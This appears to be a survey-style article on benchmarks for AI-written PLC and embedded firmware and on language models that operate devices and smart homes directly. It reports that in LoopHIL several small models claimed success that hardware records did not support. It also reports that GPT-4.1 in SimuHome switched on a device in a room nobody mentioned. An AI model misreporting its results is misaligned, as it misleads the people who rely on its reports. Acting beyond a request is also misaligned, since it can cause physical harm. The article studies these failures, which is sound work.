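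Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gripper that has to take hold of a workpiece before a lift raises it. The generated program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. In simplified form, with a wait of 0.15 seconds:

```
Grip := TRUE;
GripTimer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
IF GripTimer.Q THEN Lift := TRUE; END_IF;
```

The commands come in the right order. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a gripper may take anything from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to close, and the specification gives the model that range. On a run where the gripper needs 0.12 seconds, this program works. On a run where it needs 0.18, the lift starts about 0.03 seconds too early and leaves the workpiece behind. A program that waits for the sensor would work in both cases:

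```
Grip := TRUE;
IF Holding THEN Lift := TRUE; END_IF;
```

Suppose the reference program also contains the fixed wait. The model's program would match the reference program at every scan, but neither would reliably lift the workpiece. Both would also satisfy a property such as "the lift never starts before the close command".

PLCWorld has 100 such tasks. Half concern motion, such as positioning a table, and half material handling, such as passing a product from a gripper to a conveyor. Kim and colleagues built them around control relations found in 2,201 industrial project files, and four practitioners reviewed the specifications. Each task runs under several conditions, which vary the starting state, the speed of the devices or the requests from outside, making 473 cases in all. None of the conditions includes a stuck sensor. To test the scoring, Kim and colleagues ran a reference program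 for every task, and these programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation. They also ran 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the scoring detected the intended violation in each.

The benchmark scores task success and safety violations separately. A case succeeds if the plant reaches the required state on time and through a permitted sequence of steps. It counts as a violation if the program breaks any stated safety rule, for example by sending conflicting commands or moving a device while its interlock forbids it. An arm can deliver the part but swing through a forbidden space on the way, or it can stop halfway without harming anything.

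Each of six models wrote every program three times, in a single attempt without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and in 84.09% of the medium ones, where several functions of one job depend on each other. In the hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment or space, it succeeded in 24.51%. The other models also did far worse on hard tasks:

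| Hard tasks, % of cases | Motion: success | Motion: violation | Handling: success | Handling: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0 | 65.1 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8 | 63.0 | 22.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9 | 75.0 | 17.2 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 4.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 57.1 |

The violation rates cover only programs that ran the plant. This makes GPT-4o look better than it should on the motion tasks, because most of its programs never ran. The rates also weight every rule equally, so a brief conflict between two commands counts the same as a collision.

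Shared equipment may not explain all of the fall in success from medium to hard tasks. Hard motion tasks have 128 input and output signals on average, against 20 for medium ones, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Lack of time explains very little. When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline for the same programs, GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose only from 62.65% to 63.99%.

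Most of the safety violations occurred in cases that failed. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 889 of its 1,419 cases and broke a safety rule in 16 of those successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke one in 71 of its 758 successes, almost one in ten, and checking only that the part had arrived would have missed these violations.

Kim and colleagues also evaluated an earlier check, which covers the program's format, its declared inputs and outputs, and whether it uses only supported language features. They define the execution gap as the share of cases that pass this check but then fail the task, break a safety rule or both. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 37.33% (520 of 1,393 accepted cases). A real compiler was no better as a filter. Of the 452 cases in which the adapted AutoPLC's final program compiled, 179 (39.60%) failed in one or both of these ways.

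### When the program and its checks share a misreading

Kim and colleagues adapted four systems that check and repair their own code (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC) to their benchmark, all with GPT-5.5 as the model. In the comparison run, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 61.10% of cases. AutoPLC reached 63.00%, LLM4PLC 57.93%, SemaPLC 55.39% and Agents4PLC 52.85%. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences from GPT-5.5 alone is statistically clear.

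The safety results were also inconsistent. On hard handling tasks, AutoPLC cut the violation rate from 34.4% to 25.4%, but on hard motion tasks, SemaPLC's rate was 85.4%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.5 alone.

One program from the adapted Agents4PLC shows that a check can pass without contributing anything. In this easy task, a gripper holding a workpiece should release it onto a receiver. Input X22 turns true when the receiver has the workpiece. The model treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, so its program opens the gripper only if X22 is true. But X22 cannot become true until the gripper opens. In all three test conditions, the gripper stayed closed for the full 1,600 scans.

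The workflow had also generated properties for the model checker from the same specification, without access to the code. Two of them contained the same misreading, treating X22 as a condition for opening the gripper, and the program satisfied both. The checker did not detect the endless wait that kept the gripper from opening in the simulated plant, because it had no model of the plant and could set X22 to true at any time.

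When code and tests rest on the same misreading of the specification, passing the tests shows only that the two are consistent. Human teams have this problem too, as Boeing did with its specification for MCAS. It is easy to overlook with a language model because the code and tests arrive as separate files and look like independent work. Withholding the code from the test writer, as this workflow did, keeps the tests from copying the code's mistakes, but the test writer can still misread the specification in the same way. The simulator exposed this mistake because it followed the plant's own rule that release comes before receipt. If the same model had built the simulator from the same reading, the simulator might have let the gripper open.

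Kim and colleagues present this as one way of failing, not as a measure of how often it happens. Their records also point to more mundane causes, including that much of the checking never finished. Agents4PLC's model checker ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. LLM4PLC got formal acceptance for only one task, and that was for a model of the program's plan, not the final code. In a smaller trial of 18 tasks, AutoPLC revised its first program on only 2 and LLM4PLC on 5, so the extra work left the code unchanged for most tasks.

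Where Agents4PLC's checks finished, programs that passed every property succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, and all three failures involved the gripper. Programs that the checker found to violate a property succeeded in 49 of 53 cases, almost exactly the same share. The two groups faced different tasks, so this is not a fair comparison, but it gives no sign that the properties separated good programs from bad ones.

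### Where self-written tests help

Chen and colleagues' own system, CycleGen, first has the model write a set of tests. The model then writes five candidate programs in separate conversations that do not include the tests. CycleGen sends compiler errors back to the model for one repair, runs the candidates on the tests and returns the one that does best. Across the eight models, this raised the share of programs that passed CycleBench from 74.63% to 83.31%.

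Most of the gain came from having more attempts. Taking the first usable program out of five brought the rate to 79.94%. With the compiler repairs in place, choosing a program by its test results instead of taking the first usable one added 1.62 points, because 49 results became correct and 10 became incorrect. The whole procedure used more than nine times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as a single attempt.

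The self-written tests were often wrong. In a trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 of the test sets on the reference programs, which are correct by definition. The reference program passed every test in only 75 of the sets. Such tests can still be useful for choosing among candidates. If a test wrongly requires the pump to be on at the eighth scan, all five candidates may lose a point, which leaves their order unchanged. But if programs had to pass every test before release, these sets would have rejected a correct program nearly half the time.

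CycleGen's results do not contradict the poor results in PLCWorld, because Kim and colleagues did not test CycleGen, and Chen and colleagues scored it on whether its programs produced matching outputs, without a plant that responded to them. Chen and colleagues also tested CycleGen on the same benchmark they had used to develop it. Even with CycleGen, 94.89% of the programs compiled, and 11.59% of all the programs compiled but failed the test.

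Evidence for SemaPLC, the system that forces inputs in a running PLC environment and checks the outputs, comes from both tests and industrial use. Tu and colleagues describe a task from a coking refinery in which a setpoint should be 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, with the transmitter fault taking priority. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used one fixed value for both situations. When the agent forced the low-flow input, it read 2,500 instead of the required 500, and it then corrected the choice of setpoint. This time the expected value came from a plain statement in the requirement, which left little room for misreading.

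On 65 tasks based on descriptions of industrial plants, Tu and colleagues scored how closely the outputs of generated programs matched those of reference programs. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100 over seven models, and the best of the three older systems averaged 31.4. The advantage was largest for weaker models. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC scored 65.4 and Agents4PLC scored 63.6. That small gap may explain part of the disappointing result in PLCWorld, where every workflow used GPT-5.5. The score leaves out alarm and fault outputs, which a safety reviewer would probably check first.

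The tool cut PLC development time by an average of 45 percent, according to reports from several internal projects at KUKA, where some of the paper's authors work. A typical custom project takes about one person-month of programming and debugging. One engineer describes finishing the code for an urgent order in one day, though it still had to be commissioned at the customer's site. The reports are good evidence that engineers find the tool useful and fast, but they include no count of errors in the code or in the plants that now run it.

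### Human programmers, newer models and real plants

None of these benchmarks gave the same tasks to human engineers under the same conditions. Fakih and colleagues came closest when members of their team programmed the miniature warehouse by hand. This took 12 hours on average, compared with a few minutes for a model, but they recorded only the time, not the mistakes. PLCWorld's reference programs scored perfectly, but their purpose was to show that the tasks are solvable, so their score is not a human baseline. These results therefore don't show whether an engineer with a deadline would do better than 24.51% on the hard cases at the first attempt.

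The models tested are also less capable than the best available in December 2026, and progress between generations has been fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 2.18% of PLCWorld's cases, partly because its programs rarely ran, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.65%. Newer models may do much better on the hard tasks, particularly with tools and more than one attempt. They would need to be tested on a plant, because a high compilation rate has so far been a poor guide to whether programs work.

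Even then, the plant would be a simulation. CycleBench and PLCWorld cover only the scenarios their makers wrote, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated devices with measurements from real equipment. Their model includes the time a gripper takes to close but not the forces between its jaws and the workpiece, so a program that waits correctly for the holding signal can pass every case and still drop an oily part.

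## Firmware faults that appear only when the hardware runs

A PLC switches a pump through an output module that its manufacturer has built and tested, but a microcontroller's firmware has to handle the attached parts directly. The compiler has no information about these parts, so a program can be wrong about all of them and still compile.

### Faults between the code and the parts

Many relay boards switch on when their control pin goes low. If a program sets the pin high for "on", such a relay stops the pump when it should run and runs it when it should stop. If the water tank is empty, the pump never starts, which is only a nuisance. But if the level is already at 1.5 m, the program sets the pin low to stop the pump, the pump starts, and the water reaches the rim 30 seconds later.

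Sensor chips keep their settings in registers, small numbered memory cells whose bits select a mode or range. One wrong bit might set a washing machine's vibration sensor to a range of 8 g (eight times the acceleration of gravity) when the program assumes 2 g. Every reading is then a quarter of the true value, so the drum keeps spinning even when it is badly out of balance.

Scaling errors can be just as large. The TMP36, a common temperature sensor, puts out 0.5 V at 0 °C and 0.01 V more for each degree. The microcontroller measures this as a fraction of a reference voltage, which is 5 V on some boards and 3.3 V on others. A program that assumes 3.3 V on a 5 V board gets only 0.66 of the true voltage. At a true temperature *T*, it therefore calculates

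(0.66 × (0.5 + 0.01*T*) − 0.5) ÷ 0.01 = 0.66*T* − 17

A heater under a seed tray with a setpoint of 25 °C would stay on until the tray reached almost 64 °C.

A program can also miss a signal because it is busy. Suppose a flow meter sends a 3-millisecond pulse for every 10 millilitres, and a valve should close after 500 pulses, or 5 litres. If the program spends half its time updating a display, it misses about half the pulses, and about 10 litres flow through before the valve closes. The usual remedy is an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current work and count the pulse.

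When a sensor's cable comes loose, the variable in memory may keep its last value. If the last reading from a press's guard sensor was "closed", the press can start with the guard open. Some drivers return a special number instead. *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature sensor whose code must check for −127 °C before using the reading. A thermostat without that check would leave the heater on.

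Outputs need a safe value even before the program starts. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from power-on to the first line of the user's program. It was 4 microseconds on a simple Arduino chip, but 402 to 502 milliseconds on the ESP32-S3, a popular chip with Wi-Fi. If the pin controlling an electric door lock drifts high during that delay, the lock could release after every power cut. The program cannot prevent this because it isn't running yet, so the board needs a resistor that holds the pin low.

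A lost connection causes the opposite problem, an output that keeps its value for too long. A heater controlled over Wi-Fi may still be on hours after the router fails, because "on" was the last command it received. The firmware needs its own time limit to prevent this.

### EmbedGym

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, built a virtual workbench to measure how often AI-written firmware has faults of this kind. An emulator, a program that imitates the chip instruction by instruction, runs the same file a user would load onto the board. The emulator connects to models of 41 parts, including sensors, buttons and displays, and a circuit simulator calculates the voltages at the pins.

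The benchmark has 598 tasks on four microcontrollers. Hidden tests change the inputs at fixed times and check how the hardware responds. One test sets a temperature sensor to 31 °C, presses a button a second later, and then checks the display, the alarm light's pin and the printed message. A program must pass every check in its test.

Eight models attempted every task at three levels of feedback, which makes 14,352 attempts in all:

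| What the agent could use | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages only | 79.9% |
| Also run the program and read what it prints | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the parts | 89.1% |

When the models received only compiler messages, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when they ran. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% across models. It reached 73% for the two weakest models on Zephyr, an operating system for small devices that requires a detailed description of the board.

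Interactive testing raised each model's pass rate by 4.9 to 14.7 percentage points. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of tasks this way. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, passed 89.0% at about a quarter of a cent per task, nearly matching the 89.5% that Grok 4.6 achieved with compiler messages alone at 7.5 cents per task.

### A reading of zero

One task shows why the middle level of feedback achieved so little. The program had to switch a light sensor between its ultraviolet and visible-light modes every second and print both readings. The agent's first version set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero.

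The program compiled without errors, and the agent submitted it because it had no other evidence. When the agent could also run the program, the log repeatedly showed 0 for ultraviolet and 45,000 for visible light. Zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors, so the log was consistent with both a working program and a broken one.

The agent could control the inputs, so it set the ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the visible light to 49,380. Two seconds later the program printed 49,380 for visible light but still 0 for ultraviolet, which showed that it was faulty. The agent corrected the bit, got a reading of 1,500 and submitted the new version. If the device were meant to sound a buzzer in strong sunlight, the first version would have stayed silent.

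Many faults stay hidden while a device sits idle, because no reading crosses a threshold and nobody presses a button. Among tasks with analogue inputs that the agent had failed with only compiler messages to go on, 29% passed when it could read the log and 83% when it could change the inputs. The figures were 21% and 27% for tasks with a network partner, where exchanging messages already produces useful log entries without deliberate changes to the inputs.

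When the agents received the log as well as compiler messages, 7.1% of tasks that had failed with compiler messages alone now passed, and 6.1% that had passed now failed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the new failures to idle readings that misled the agents into changing correct code. Each level was a separate run, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

In 33.0% of 309 failures that the agents fixed with interactive testing, changing an input exposed a reversed threshold or pin polarity. Another 27.2% were faults such as a wrong register address, control bit or scaling formula.

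Agents with access to the workbench didn't always use it well. They had tested with changing inputs in 96.8% of 501 attempts that still failed. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked the fault even though it was visible in its own test output. In another 34.9%, it had tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed.

### Checks that accept faulty firmware

Yang and colleagues built AutoEmbed, which writes programs and loads them onto physical boards. They tested it with 71 hardware modules and report that it completed 86.5% of 355 tasks. However, this score depends on whether the program calls the right library functions with the right parameters. During development, a second model checks the program by reading debug messages that the first model wrote into the code.

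Such messages prove very little, as the paper's own example shows. An LED should light up above 30 °C, but the faulty code sets its pin low at that temperature, which turns it off. The next line of the published code prints "LED turned ON". The sample log instead contains "LED turned OFF", and the checking model finds the mistake. The published code would have produced a log with no sign of the fault.

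Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of check with their hardware tests. Of the programs that a compile-only check accepted, 29.0% to 38.7% were faulty, depending on the microcontroller. Of those accepted by the check based on messages the program itself prints, 24.9% to 37.6% were faulty.

*When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025) describes an extreme case from an older generation of models. A program meant to run an image classifier on a small board had the right headers and compiled, but it only read a colour sensor and never called the classifier.

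Other faults are easy to notice. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Embedded Systems Programming in Microcontroller-Driven IoT Applications* (Babiuch and Smutny, 2026) tested 27 models on eight tasks for an ESP32 board. On the two simplest tasks, 19 and 23 models produced code that compiled at the first attempt. Only three completed the hardest task without an error, which was to build a full chain from sensor to online dashboard. The most common cause of failure was a library that did not exist or that the program used wrongly. An invented library wastes the developer's time, but the program never reaches the device. All eight tasks involved measuring and reporting, so the results are weak evidence about code that controls pumps or heaters.

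### Virtual parts and physical boards

EmbedGym's results depend on how well its virtual parts imitate real ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues chose 30 tasks, took one program that passed in simulation and one that failed for each, and ran all 60 on physical boards. The results matched the simulation in 59 cases. All 30 passing programs worked, but with a sample this small, the true rate of false passes could still be nearly 10%.

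The simulation and the physical board gave different results in only one case, which involved a compass chip. According to its datasheet, the chip holds back new readings until the program has read all three axes. The program read only two, so in the simulation the heading froze at its first value. The physical board had a cheap copy of the chip that lacked this restriction, so the faulty program seemed to work. If a manufacturer tested on the copy and later switched to the original, the compasses it shipped would freeze.

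AI models also built most of the workbench, which raises the problem of shared misreadings that Kim and colleagues found in PLC programs. GPT-6.1 Sol, the model with the highest score, wrote the virtual parts and the tasks, which may have given it some advantage. But two checks used evidence from outside the model. The virtual parts had to work with driver libraries that people already use on real hardware, and a person checked the reference programs on physical boards.

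An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used physical boards throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote firmware for 42 tasks on each of three boards, and a person watched what the hardware did. On the first attempt, 115 of the 126 programs compiled, but 28 of those 115 (24%) misbehaved. The rate in EmbedGym was similar, though the tasks and the model were different.

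The researchers then gave the model short notes by experienced engineers, with advice such as recording each pin's polarity once, in the board description, and setting an output's level immediately after configuring it. All 126 programs now compiled and only 6 misbehaved. With notes that a model had written from memory, 35 misbehaved, slightly more than with no notes. The engineers had seen the model's earlier failures on these same tasks, so their notes would probably help less on new ones.

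Two tasks still failed after five attempts with the engineers' notes, and better code could not have solved either. In one, a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt board unstable. In the other, the program had to recognise which way a knob was turning, but makes of knob differ in how they signal clockwise, and the task didn't specify the make.

Li and colleagues supplied the correct wiring with every task, but a hobbyist may ask the model for the wiring too. In Song, Lee and Jeon (2026), *PCEVAL*, the best of 13 older models wrote working code for 68.0% of the wiring layouts it received, but produced a usable layout itself only 45.2% of the time. The most common wiring error was a conflict between connections at a pin. Code that is correct for the diagram can still drive the wrong part in the physical circuit.

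A fault can go unnoticed even on a physical board unless somebody measures the right thing. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on setting up radio links between real devices. If the transmitter's timer is off by half a percent, the transmitter's program runs without an error, but the receiver rejects the packets. With the hardware attached and ordinary coding tools, the models completed 13 of 24 runs. They completed 19 when they also had measuring instruments, expert notes and automatic checks that identified the faulty device. On the hardest task, the completion rate rose from one in six to five in six.

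In 7 of the 11 unsuccessful runs with ordinary tools, the model reported results that met the target, but the hardware records did not support them. All seven came from the two smallest models. Someone who read only the models' reports would have counted 20 successes instead of 13.

### When readings stop arriving

EmbedGym mostly tests whether a program uses its parts correctly. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, concentrated on the control logic, including what the program does when its information is missing or out of date. Their benchmark, published in the *Journal of Systems Architecture*, runs ESP32 firmware in an emulator connected to five simulated plants:

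- A tank whose pump starts below a level of 30 and stops above 80. In between, the pump stays as it was. If no valid reading arrives for more than a second, the pump must stop.
- A heated chamber that responds slowly, so the heater has to switch off early when the temperature is rising. It must never pass 56 °C.
- A pressure vessel with a door. The vent stays open until the program has valid readings of both the pressure and the door, and an open door overrides everything else. The compressor must never run with the vent open.
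- A mixing tank whose heater may run only if there is enough liquid in the tank.
- A filter tank that filters, settles and drains in order, and starts again if the water turns cloudy on the way.

Seven models attempted each task three times in four feedback settings, or 420 runs in all. In the first setting, they had one attempt and no testing tools. In the second, which García-Carrasco and colleagues treat as the most realistic, they could build, run and test the program before submitting it once. The other two settings allowed repeated submissions, with either a bare pass or fail in return or a detailed error report. Each cell below shows the number of passes in 15 runs:

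| Model | One attempt | Own tests | Pass or fail | Error report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 420 runs, 180 passed. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 15 runs per cell only gaps of roughly 45 percentage points or more would show up reliably. Overall, being able to run their own tests hardly helped any of the models, while an error report helped some of the weaker ones a good deal. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could often repair a fault that had been described to it, but it rarely found the fault itself.

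The results are reported by task, so they give no separate failure rates for stale readings, timeouts or interlocks. But a program had to handle all three correctly to pass the pressure-vessel task. In the realistic setting, GPT-5.4 passed it in all three runs and Qwen3.5-27B in two. Programs from the smaller Qwen models typically failed the basic logic tests that came before the vessel simulation. The filter-tank task was harder, and only GPT-5.4 passed it in this setting, in two of three runs.

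An agent can easily write tests that miss these rules. On the simplest task, it might check that the pump starts at a level of 25 and stops at 85, see both tests pass and submit the program. Neither test covers what happens at a level of 50, or after a second without a sensor reading.

GPT-5.4's 14 passes out of 15 apply only to control logic. The firmware receives its readings as lines of text, such as a level of 25, and sends its commands the same way, so it has no pin polarity to get wrong and no voltages to convert.

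### What short tests on new parts leave out

EmbedGym starts its clock when the user's program begins, so its tests don't cover what the pins do during the half second before. They also leave out most of what happens later. Li and colleagues needed about 100 hours to check their programs on physical boards, or roughly three minutes per program.

Some faults take weeks to appear. An Arduino counts the milliseconds since it started in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. This line should water a plant once a day:

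```
if (millis() >= next) { water(); next += DAY; }
```

On day 49 the program waters the plant and adds a day to `next`. The sum is too large for 32 bits, so `next` wraps round to about 0.3 days. The counter is still at 49 days, so the condition is immediately true again, and the program waters the plant 49 more times in a row before `next` passes the counter.

A program can pass every test and still wear out the hardware it controls. Small relays are often rated for around 100,000 switchings under load. If a program uses a single threshold and the reading hovers around it, the relay may switch once a second and use up its rated life in 28 hours. Its contacts may then weld together, and a pump connected to it would keep running whatever the program does. The tank task in the ESP32 benchmark prevents rapid switching by requiring a wide band between two thresholds, but the benchmark's simulated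 relays don't wear out.

Heat changes the speed of the simple clock circuits inside many microcontrollers, so the half-percent error that broke the radio link could develop in a box on a sunny wall long after the firmware passed its indoor bench test. Electrical noise is also hard to reproduce. A pump motor can briefly pull down the supply voltage when it starts and restart the microcontroller, sending the outputs through their start-up state again while the plant is running.

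Worn connectors and faulty chips often fail only now and then. Yang and colleagues note that AutoEmbed cannot diagnose intermittent errors on the wires between a microcontroller and its sensors, so its users have to check the hardware by hand. A coding agent that meets such an error may rewrite a correct program, and if a loose wire happens to make contact during the next test, the new version will appear to have fixed the error.

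## When the model itself issues the commands

When a model controls a device live, there is no program for anyone to inspect, whereas a coding agent that misreads a loose wire at least leaves its code behind.

A test of the tank's fixed program stays valid until somebody changes the program, but a model may answer the same reading differently each time, so a right answer at 1.50 m is only one sample. To be 95 percent sure that the model makes at most one error in 1,000 decisions, an engineer would need about 3,000 tests without an error. Even that error rate might be too high, because a model that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day and would give a wrong command on about three days in four. Developers can usually reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but a small change in the input, such as a different time stamp, may still change the command.

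Models have an advantage when something happens that the programmer didn't think of. For example, if the level sensor sticks at 0.5 m, the water reaches the rim 130 seconds later. A model that checks once a minute would detect within 60 seconds that the pump is running but the reading has hardly moved. The water could be at 1.10 m by then, and allowing for the pump's 4-second run-on, the model would have at least 66 seconds to identify the sensor as faulty and stop the pump. A programmer who had thought of a stuck sensor could have written the same check in a line or two, so the advantage is limited to faults that nobody listed.

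### The tank with one reading a minute

The same model would flood the floor on an ordinary day with a working sensor. Between two readings the level can rise by

60 s × 0.01 m/s = 0.60 m

The margin between the target of 1.5 m and the rim is only 0.30 m. If a reading is 1.49 m, the model correctly leaves the pump on. The water reaches the rim 31 seconds later, 29 seconds before the next reading. With the run-on, the tank overflows for 33 seconds and spills 165 litres, even if the model answers instantly.

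In practice, the model takes a while to answer. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang et al., 2025) timed models operating devices in a simulated home. GPT-4.1 took 23 seconds on average to carry out a direct command, and GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, took 79. These times cover several steps, such as looking up which devices a room has, so a single decision about a pump should be quicker, but another 5 litres spill onto the floor for every second the model spends deciding.

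For the water to stay in, the time between readings plus the time to answer must come to less than 26 seconds. Telling the model to stop the pump earlier is a poor substitute. With a reading every 60 seconds and an answer after 23, it would have to stop at any reading of

1.80 m − 0.60 m − 0.23 m − 0.04 m = 0.93 m

or more. The tank would then end up anywhere between 1.20 m and the rim, depending on when the readings happened to fall.

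The model could also calculate in advance when the pump should stop. At a reading of 1.20 m it might order the pump to run for exactly 26 more seconds, which with the run-on brings the water to 1.50 m. This works if something at the pump counts the seconds and switches it off, but then a program controls the stop instead of the model. A smaller pump would help more. At a tenth of the flow the level rises 6 cm a minute, so a model that gets one reading a minute has plenty of time to stop the pump.

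### A fast program under a slow model

The usual remedy is to put the model in an outer loop, where it only adjusts the settings of a fixed program that runs the device.

*Closing the Loop*, a blog post about a small home laboratory, describes a working system in which Claude adjusts the settings of a short program that controls an electric radiator. The radiator heats a room containing cultures that overheating would kill. The program checks the temperature every 30 seconds, turning the radiator on below 22.6 °C and off above 23.0 °C. Every 15 minutes, Claude reads the program's log, judges, for example, whether the relay is switching too often, and rewrites the settings file if it sees a reason to. The program reads that file on every pass, so a new setting takes effect within 30 seconds. The builder had considered letting Claude switch the radiator directly every 15 minutes, but the room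 warms within minutes and could stay too hot for most of the time until Claude's next check.

The program also turns the heater off whenever it can't reach the sensor, can't read its settings, or finds that the latest reading is more than five minutes old. The last rule applied minutes after the builder installed it. A loose wire had stopped the sensor's readings, and the latest one, 18.1 °C, was almost seven hours old. A separate thermometer showed 20.8 °C. According to the post, the rule prevented needless heating. That isn't quite right, since 20.8 °C is also below the lower limit and the heater came on as soon as readings resumed. But without the rule, the heater would never have switched off, because the stored reading would have stayed at 18.1 °C and never reached the 23.0 °C cutoff.

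This division of work also limits the harm when the model doesn't respond. *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), a post about the same laboratory, reports that after a restart the web server came back by itself but Claude's loop did not, because the builder had started it by hand in a terminal session. At that stage Claude apparently only monitored the room. If the heater had depended on Claude alone, the temperature would have gone uncontrolled until the builder noticed. A thermostat program running underneath would have kept the room at the last setpoint. The builder has since made the loop start automatically.

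Two weaknesses remain. The fast program follows whatever settings it receives, so if Claude wrote 28 instead of 22.8, the room would go to 28 °C unless the program rejected values outside a range set by a person. That range is one of the limits that have to be kept outside the model. The arrangement also loses some of the model's advantage in handling unforeseen faults, because a model that reviews the tank's log every 15 minutes will detect the stuck sensor long after the tank has overflowed. The fast program or hardware has to handle any fault that develops faster than the model checks for it.

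### Tests in simulated homes

Smart-home simulators have produced much of the evidence on how well language models choose commands. *SMH-Bench* (June 2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has the broadest set of tasks, with 1,100 set in homes that range from small flats to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. The model receives a request in everyday language and acts through the same kind of interface a real home would offer. The simulator then compares the state of the home with the intended one.

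Thirteen models took the test in two ways. In one, the model got a summary of the whole home and had to give its answer in one go. In the other, it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices, and had to look up the rest and act step by step. The table gives results for the step-by-step setting, which is closer to a real installation:

| % of tasks completed | One device | Several devices | Ambiguous request | Automation |
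|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 81.2 | 91.3 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.3 | 52.8 | 85.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3 | 45.6 | 72.0 | 21.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average across all seven categories, at 85.2%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a better guide to what is hard than to how well current models perform.

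Given an ambiguous request such as "the room is too dark", the model has to work out which lamps or curtains to adjust. In another task, the user wants the oven to heat up lunch but doesn't give a time. The model should ask for one and start the oven only after the user answers "five minutes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.3% of the ambiguous tasks when it had to answer in one go, and 91.3% when it had access to the home and could look things up first. Among DeepSeek-V3.2's failures in the one-go setting, a common error was acting immediately on too little information.

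A task also fails if the model changes a device that the request didn't cover. For example, if the request is to dim living-room lights that are above 80 percent brightness to 40 percent, a model that does this correctly but also changes the bedroom lamp from 35 to 40 percent fails. The rule is sensible, but *SMH-Bench* has no error category for such changes, so its results don't show how often they happen. The success rates also don't show how much harm the failures would do, because unlocking the wrong door would count the same as giving an invalid command. The most common error in DeepSeek-V3.2's failures was a missing or badly formed answer. The simulator rejects an invalid command and leaves the home unchanged, which in a real house would only annoy the user.

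#### Requests that cannot be carried out

People ask for things that their home can't do, such as opening curtains in a room that has none, and the model should say so. To test this, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *HomeBench*, a set of 100 virtual homes and more than 170,000 instructions, some valid, some impossible and some a mixture. They gave 13 models the full list of devices and functions in the home, and counted an instruction as a success only if the model handled every part of it correctly.

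GPT-4o recognised 79% of the impossible requests that concerned a single device. When a request named several devices and every part was impossible, it succeeded in none of 97 cases, but it succeeded in 60 of them when its instructions included four worked examples. This large improvement suggests that GPT-4o had partly misunderstood what form the answer should take, so the original zero probably understates its ability. Mixed requests, with about six devices each, remained hard even with examples, and the best result was 38.49%, from o3-mini.

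Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, ran newer models on 250 of the mixed requests and report a best score of 89.9%, from a Grok model with tuned instructions. This is an F1 score, which combines the share of issued commands that were right with the share of required commands that the model issued. It isn't comparable with the earlier 38.49%, which is the share of requests completed entirely correctly, because a model can get one device in six wrong and still have a high F1 score. o3-mini had already reached 85.57% on the same kind of measure, so the gain is about four points. How often the newer models get a whole request right is unknown.

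In the simulated home of Seo and colleagues, a wrong answer to an impossible request can have a physical effect. When asked to raise the kitchen temperature with a heat pump that the kitchen doesn't have, GPT-4.1 finds that the device is missing and then switches on the one in the living room, even though nobody mentioned that room.

The benchmark has 600 episodes, half of them impossible for one reason or another. Sometimes the device doesn't exist, sometimes it is already running at full power, and sometimes the times in the request contradict each other. The simulator updates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second, so an air conditioner cools its room gradually. Of the 18 models, GPT-5.1 did best overall and GPT-4.1 best among those without extended reasoning. Each cell below covers 50 episodes:

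| % success | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
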